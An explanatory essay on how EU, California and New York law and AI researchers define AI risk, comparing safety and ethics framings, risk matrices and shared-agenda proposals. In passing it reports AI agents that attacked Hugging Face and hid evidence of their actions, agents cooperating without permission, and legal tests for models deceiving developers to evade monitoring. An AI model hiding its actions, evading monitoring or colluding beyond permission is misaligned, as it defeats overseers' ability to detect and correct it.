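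Much could then depend on what counts as a single incident, which the law doesn't define. Suppose a developer releases a faulty update, and the chatbot gives 60 people the same fatal advice within a day. A lawyer could argue that the update was one incident. This would be harder to argue if the deaths happened over two years and for different reasons. Even if there was only one incident, giving bad advice doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of conduct on the list.

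California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which have a lower threshold. Loss of control over a frontier model counts if it causes even one death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 injured no one, but some of them hid evidence of their actions. Whether the attack would qualify depends on facts such as whom they deceived and how much computing power OpenAI had used to train them.

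New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's law also specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property.

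Both states changed their thresholds while the bills were under discussion. An early California State Assembly analysis puts the state's threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and a later one puts it at more than 50. New York's earlier version set the threshold at 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Under the earlier drafts, the attack that killed 60 people would have fallen short unless it had also seriously injured about 40 others. Lawmakers had to decide how bad an event should be before it justified the law's demands on developers, and no discovery about AI could show whether 50 or 100 was the correct number.

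### Which cases the definitions cover

The table's second column summarises what each text requires. The last three columns are inferences from the wording, which a court might interpret differently.

| Definition | What the text requires | Hiring: two million wrongly rejected | Chatbot: 60 separate deaths | Attack: 60 deaths at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" in the AI Act | A probability of harm, combined with its severity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
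| "Systemic risk" in the AI Act | A risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale | Doubtful | Arguable | Probably, if the attack relied on advanced capabilities |
| The EU code's four compulsory risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | No | Only if the chatbot strategically manipulates people on a large scale | Yes, if the attackers use one of these weapons or a sophisticated cyberattack |
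| "Serious incident" in the AI Act | One death, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, among other harms | Yes, if it breaches such a law | Yes, for each death | Probably |
| "Catastrophic risk" in California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind | No | No, unless the deaths count as one incident of a listed kind | Yes, if a frontier model does something on the list |
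| "Catastrophic risk" in New York, from January 2027 | Almost the same as in California | No | As in California | As in California |

The hiring case falls outside the American definitions even if the losses are very large. If each of the two million applicants lost just over $500, the total would exceed $1 billion. But lost wages may not count as property, the rejections would probably count as separate incidents, and a system that rejects job applications does none of the things on the list.

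Whether the rules cover the attack depends on the weapon. If the killers used guns and asked an AI model only to help them plan a route, neither state's definition would apply, nor would any of the code's four compulsory risks, even though the death toll would be the same as in a chemical attack. Lawmakers singled out large losses that arise in one of a few ways they associate with advanced AI.

### The case for narrow definitions

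A harm can fall outside one law because another law deals with it. Most state laws and bills on AI in the United States focus on matters such as bias and discrimination, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, which makes New York's RAISE Act an exception. The New York State Senate's text of the act specifies that its duties add to those under other laws. New York is also concerned with unfair hiring, even though the act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it.

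Narrow definitions also limit the burden of regulation. California's legislators wanted warning of dangers from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In the EU, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days to test a model for most systemic risks, so each risk added to the compulsory list takes up more of skilled people's time. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs asked the Commission to apply these obligations only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

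Companies and regulators also need to know who has to comply. California asks its Department of Technology to recommend improvements to some definitions every year from 2027, and wants developers to know as early as possible, ideally before they train a model, whether the law will apply. A threshold based on computing power helps because developers can calculate in advance how much a model will use, but it is a rough guide to danger. The drafters of the EU code warned that the AI Act's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover hundreds of models. A company that trains its models more efficiently could also build a very capable one while staying below California's threshold.

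These are good reasons to limit a particular law, but only if other laws cover the rest. The EU's drafters relied on the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to cover many threats to fundamental rights. The EU has since delayed those rules until the end of 2027, so the drafters' argument is weaker than when they wrote the code. California's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so nobody has to ask each year whether harm from many small incidents has become large enough to include.

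### The remit of public bodies

Public bodies that don't regulate anyone also have to decide which dangers to study. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department called the change a "reset" (DSIT, 2025), and the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

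The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start, and Kyle said its work "won't change". But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics who saw a shift from safety to national security, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. If Hogarth is right, the announcement had little effect on the staff's daily work, but ethics researchers still learned from it that they would have to look elsewhere for government research on bias.

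In all of Kyle's examples, somebody causes the harm on purpose. The examples include many small harms as well as single disasters, since fraud usually consists of thousands of separate crimes. A remit limited to deliberate harm would clearly cover the attack. It would not cover the hiring case, which is a matter of bias, and it probably wouldn't cover the chatbot deaths unless someone had set out to cause them.

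The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, has also narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition discussed bias, privacy and environmental damage alongside weapons and loss of control. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. Its main headings are criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy. Bias no longer has its own section. But the list includes harms that are already common, such as scams, so the report hasn't simply replaced present harms with future ones.

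### Regulating risks or protecting rights

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that treating AI's harms as risks, as these definitions do, is a choice with predictable drawbacks. Regulators who take this approach tend to fix a technology so that people can keep using it, and may not ask whether anyone should use it. They deal best with harms they can measure. They can present political decisions as technical ones, and they seldom compensate the people who get hurt.

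If the employer in the hiring case has its software audited and halves the rate of wrongful rejections, the risk falls by half by the usual measure, and a regulator may be satisfied. But the two million people the system has already rejected still have no job, explanation or compensation, and nobody has asked them whether they want software to judge them.

New York's law has the same problem in cases of mass death. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only for failing to publish or submit required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents, or breaking the developer's own safety framework. A developer that met these requirements would owe no such penalty, even if its model helped kill 60 people in an attack. The law also gives victims' families no new right to sue, though it leaves their rights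 under other laws intact.

A rights-based law starts with what each person may demand. An applicant might be entitled to know that software assessed her, to receive the reasons, to have a person review the decision and to claim damages if it was discriminatory. She would have the same claim whether the system had wrongly rejected two million people or only her. The EU already combines this approach with risk regulation to some extent. Its data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by computers, and the AI Act bans some practices outright instead of requiring companies to reduce their risk.

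Rights have weaknesses too. A rejected applicant can't tell from one letter that the software treats her whole group worse, so many people with a good claim will never make it. An auditor with thousands of applications can detect the pattern. Lawsuits also usually come after the damage, which is too late if a catastrophe kills the people who could have sued or does more damage than any company could pay for. To prevent extinction, a law that makes developers look for dangers in advance is much more useful than a right to compensation.

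A legislature can use both methods. A separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. The 60 chatbot deaths would probably fall outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk, but they could still lead to claims for damages if the chatbot counted as a companion and its operator had no such procedure.

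## Proposals for a shared account of AI risk

A legislature can define risk differently in different laws, but researchers who apply for the same grants and advise the same ministers have looked for an approach they could all use. Some propose a wider definition of AI safety or a common way to compare dangers. Others would keep the existing definitions and look for work that researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with catastrophic risk already want to do.

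### A wider definition of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Both an audit of hiring software and research on controlling a superintelligent machine would count.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which actually guides their decisions. For example, a chess club might describe itself as open to anyone who loves the game but admit only people who win tournaments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a similar mismatch in Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field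 as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" but says it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

They judge each concept by how well it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and how well it helps reduce the harm that AI does.

Proponents of a shared account argue that a definition limited to future catastrophes does not explain what work in the field has in common, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training data contained such text, so it would be odd to study only one of these as a safety problem.

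Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, provide some support for this. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Only 28 dealt with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, while more than a third were about interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers. The sample leaves out preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work, so the true share of research on catastrophic risk may be higher.

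To show that their definition would also reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and another automatically puts future catastrophes first. They expect the first community to prevent more harm. It would still put work on catastrophes first if that work were likely to prevent the most harm, but they suspect it isn't.

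This comparison assumes that people can agree on which projects prevent the most harm. Ana and Ben, the foundation's two assessors, both want to reduce harm from AI, but they disagree about the probability of extinction and perhaps about how to compare an unfair rejection with a death. A wider definition of AI safety doesn't settle either question. A community that covers every harm also isn't always more effective. A city is probably safer with a fire brigade that concentrates on fires and doesn't rank them against burglaries, provided the city also has a police force.

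People who adopt the word "safety" can also still disagree about priorities. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. Car makers had promoted a view of safety that covered drivers' behaviour and the design of roads, but not the design of cars. The paper applies Nader's criticism to AI and concludes that AI safety should focus on harms that marginalised communities suffer now. Ben could accept the paper's broad view of safety but reject that conclusion.

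The wider definition still excludes part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people who have already been harmed often have little to do with preventing harm. Ana's case for compensating last year's rejected applicants would therefore fall largely outside AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that AI companies stop having separate ethics and safety teams. A company that followed this advice could end up with nobody responsible for compensation.

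Silva and Oduro warn against absorbing research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms. They found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. This is partly because they assigned each paper to only one field and counted papers mainly about discrimination as ethics. But they also found that about 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1 per cent studied people. If ethics researchers joined a field with these habits, reviewers might ask them for benchmark scores even when interviews would reveal more about the harm.

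A company can nevertheless adopt a wide definition of risk and act on it. Most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold at which discrimination triggers safeguards, according to Silva and Oduro, but NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee.

### What happens when "safety" spreads

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) shows that the meaning of "safety" has already widened a great deal. The paper starts from safety engineering, where a system is usually considered safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts connected with harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children, but now also covers adults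 who shun a colleague at work.

In AI, the meaning of "safety" has expanded to include milder harms, such as the distress a chatbot can cause a lonely user, and new kinds of harm. Fearnley and Habli count both systemic injustice and human extinction among the new kinds. If they are right, neither community can claim that "safety" has always referred to its main concern.

Fearnley and Habli are more convincing about injustice than about extinction. Engineers already count the deaths a factory explosion could cause, so they don't need a new concept of harm to count eight billion deaths. They point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy, which is further from engineers' concerns. But extinction seems to differ from more familiar risks mainly in how little evidence anyone has about its probability, rather than in the kind of harm involved.

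Proponents of a shared account see benefits in a wider meaning of "risk". Analysts who look for many kinds of harm may notice how one contributes to another. Developers may also have to be more explicit when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If "safe" might or might not include freedom from discrimination, the developer has to say whether anyone tested for it.

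Using "safety" so broadly causes quarrels within the field and gives it more work than any discipline could handle. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The word's vagueness also makes it easier for companies to present ordinary model improvements as progress on safety.

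*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) uses the question of whether air pollution is a car safety issue to illustrate how hard it is to draw a boundary. There is a good case that it is, because exhaust fumes kill people. But a government that agrees may still want different specialists to measure fumes and test brakes, so deciding what "safety" means doesn't determine how to divide the work.

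Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the spread has been good or bad overall. They ask researchers to state which meaning they are using, which would take very little effort. Bristow and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between the general concept of AI safety and particular conceptions of it, which would let a critic reject longtermists' conception without rejecting AI safety itself.

Another option is to leave the term loosely defined. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* describes AI safety as a "boundary object", something that different communities can share without agreeing on a precise definition. This may help them talk to each other, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know which tests to pass. A model could meet the standards of SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024, and still fail those of the White House's Blueprint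 for an AI Bill of Rights.

### A common risk matrix

Companies often have to prepare for frequent small losses and rare disasters at the same time. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that AI researchers borrow one of their tools, the risk matrix. This is a grid that shows how likely each danger is and how much damage it would do. They tentatively place bias and runaway AI in opposite corners:

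| | Lower impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Bias and discrimination | |
| Unlikely | | Runaway AI that causes human extinction |

Someone who puts a danger on the grid doesn't have to support action against it. Risk managers can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it (for instance by buying insurance), or stop the activity that causes it. Ana could therefore put extinction on the grid and recommend tolerating the risk for now.

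Sætra and Danaher also separate evaluating a risk from the politics of discussing it. Ana might believe that the probability of extinction is 1 in 100,000 and that a minister's speech about extinction would help AI companies avoid rules against discrimination. Ben could challenge her estimate with evidence about AI and her prediction with evidence about politics. If they don't separate the two questions, Ana may lower her estimate because she dislikes the people who talk about extinction, and Ben may assume her political objection is only an excuse for ignoring the danger.

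This distinction is useful with or without a matrix, and matrices have serious defects. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculates that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can fall in the same square. If the lowest band covers every probability below 10 per cent, Ana's 1 in 100,000 and Ben's 1 in 20 are both in it, and they would appear to agree about extinction even though their estimates differ by a factor of 5,000.

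Narrower bands would help with that problem, but a matrix can also put dangers in the wrong order. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, and the matrix divides both probability and severity at 50. A danger in the lower half on both gets low priority, and a danger in the upper half on only one gets medium priority:

| Danger | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Priority in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
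| Frequent nuisance | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| Occasional accident | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| Rare disaster | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

The accident has four times the expected harm of either of the other dangers but gets the lowest priority. In this example, each danger's probability and severity add up to 75. Whenever that is true and the matrix gives two dangers different priorities, it ranks them in the wrong order, so a manager would do better to choose between them at random.

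Cox warns that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more severe dangers are less likely. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common. Discrimination and extinction fit it, since discrimination is frequent and extinction would be far more severe.

Severity is partly a matter of judgement, so two people can give the same danger opposite ratings, for example if one counts only deaths. A danger's position on the grid also doesn't show how much a given sum would reduce it, so managers can't decide how to spend money from that position alone. A grid that treats each danger separately would miss accumulative existential risk, which depends on how smaller disruptions combine.

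Sætra and Danaher themselves doubt that the sharpest critics would agree to fill in a matrix. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, and Gebru and Torres connect such warnings with an ideology rooted in eugenics. Someone who holds these views may distrust the motives behind the warnings and think a shared matrix makes extinction look like a more respectable concern than it is, even if the matrix helps people compare estimates and everyone can set the probability as low as they like.

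### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend what legal scholars call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They think this works best when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies adopted.

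Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the two AI communities could cooperate: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on the use of AI to manipulate or control citizens. For example, Ana and Ben could support the same bill to limit AI surveillance without discussing their reasons. Ana might support it because governments often use AI surveillance against minorities, and Ben because a future government with more powerful AI could use surveillance to impose its values permanently.

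Some historical evidence suggests that unity can be effective. Stix and Maas describe how a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature in 2003. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s united behind concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the treaty of 1972. But those scientists also developed and promoted a common understanding of nuclear deterrence, so their success does not show that people can unite without shared reasons.

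Stix and Maas acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose can break down when circumstances change, because the parties haven't established how far they agree. Suppose Ana and Ben both support a law that makes companies report serious AI incidents. The responsible agency receives 50,000 reports in its first year and has enough staff to investigate 500. Ana wants it to start with discrimination and Ben with models that evaded control. They agreed that companies should report incidents, but never discussed which ones mattered most.

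An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the wording is too vague, they may have agreed on very little. Almost anyone can support "responsible AI development", so Stix and Maas advise people to agree on specific measures instead. The EU's experience supports this advice. Lawmakers agreed that developers should assess "systemic risk", but the argument over discrimination continued when experts had to write the list of risks that developers must assess.

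### Working on shared problems

The two communities could also do research together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that very few papers combine the two fields' ideas. They recommend starting with problems that neither field can solve well alone, and they don't ask researchers to merge their communities or adopt a common philosophy.

One such problem is that a safeguard against one harm can cause another. Filters that remove toxic language can also remove harmless messages, and researchers have found that they do this more often to speakers of African American English. Safety researchers and ethics researchers could test the same filter together. With invented figures, they might find:

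| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless messages in African American English blocked | Other harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 8% | 2% |
| Moderate | 95% | 3% | 1% |

A safety researcher working alone might have published only the first column of figures, and an ethics researcher only the other two. With all three columns, they can look for a better filter. If they can't find one, they will still have to decide whether blocking an extra 4 per cent of dangerous requests justifies silencing a larger number of harmless speakers, which the experiment can't settle.

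Another shared problem is how large numbers of AI systems behave together, even if each seems acceptable on its own. Ana might worry that hundreds of employers will reject the same applicant because they all use the same model, and Ben that hundreds of agents will cooperate without permission, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Both need methods for studying groups of systems, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on such problems among those that engaged with the other field or combined ideas from both.

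Joint technical work of this kind is still rare. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified as critical bridging dealt with making models resistant to attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers that showed little interest in the other field. Researchers may have overlooked good opportunities, or many technical problems may not need both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave out cases where the fields' goals may be incompatible, such as whether society should try to build superintelligent machines at all. They accept that confrontation or separate work is sometimes better. They also call for a vocabulary that distinguishes disputes about facts from conflicts of values.

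### Reporting four things instead of one

Anyone who describes a risk could help with that by reporting its probability, size, distribution and supporting evidence separately. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, put several kinds of harm on one scale. For two of the dangers in the foundation's table, a separate report might look like this:

| | Hiring software unfairly rejects qualified women | An AI system escapes human control and kills everyone |
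|---|---|---|
| Probability within ten years | Certain | 1 in 100,000 according to Ana, 1 in 20 according to Ben |
| Size | 100,000 women rejected | 8 billion deaths |
| Distribution | Women bear the harm and employers gain | Everyone dies, though developers and their customers gain most beforehand |
| Strength of evidence | Good, if auditors have tested the software | Weak, with no past cases and only partial evidence from incidents |

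The strength of the evidence needs its own row because a probability doesn't show it. A figure of 5 per cent might come from thousands of audits or one person's guess. If a new study put the figure at 10 per cent, the auditors would have little reason to change their estimate, but the person who guessed might have to double theirs. The foundation should also be more willing to pay for research when the evidence is weak and better evidence could change its decision.

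Sometimes the separate facts are enough to decide. If one hiring tool makes fewer mistakes than another, spreads them more fairly and has better evidence behind it, an employer who cares only about these things can choose it without deciding how much each matters. This won't work when choosing between preventing discrimination and preventing extinction, because discrimination is more certain and extinction would be a far greater harm.

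Many reports would also contain gaps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) concludes that AI developers and regulators have failed to introduce quantified risk assessments that match the possible impact of AI systems. It adds that no existing method can guarantee safety. A company could fill in only the rows that make its product look good, so regulators would have to require an entry in every row, even if that entry is "unknown".

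The strongest objection to keeping the facts separate is that busy people want one number. If a report doesn't give one, ministers may combine the facts in their heads, using weights nobody else can see, or look only at the row that supports what they already wanted to do. A foundation that needs a single ranking can reduce this problem by publishing its weights next to the separate facts. Ana and Ben could then each substitute their own weights and see whether the ranking changes.
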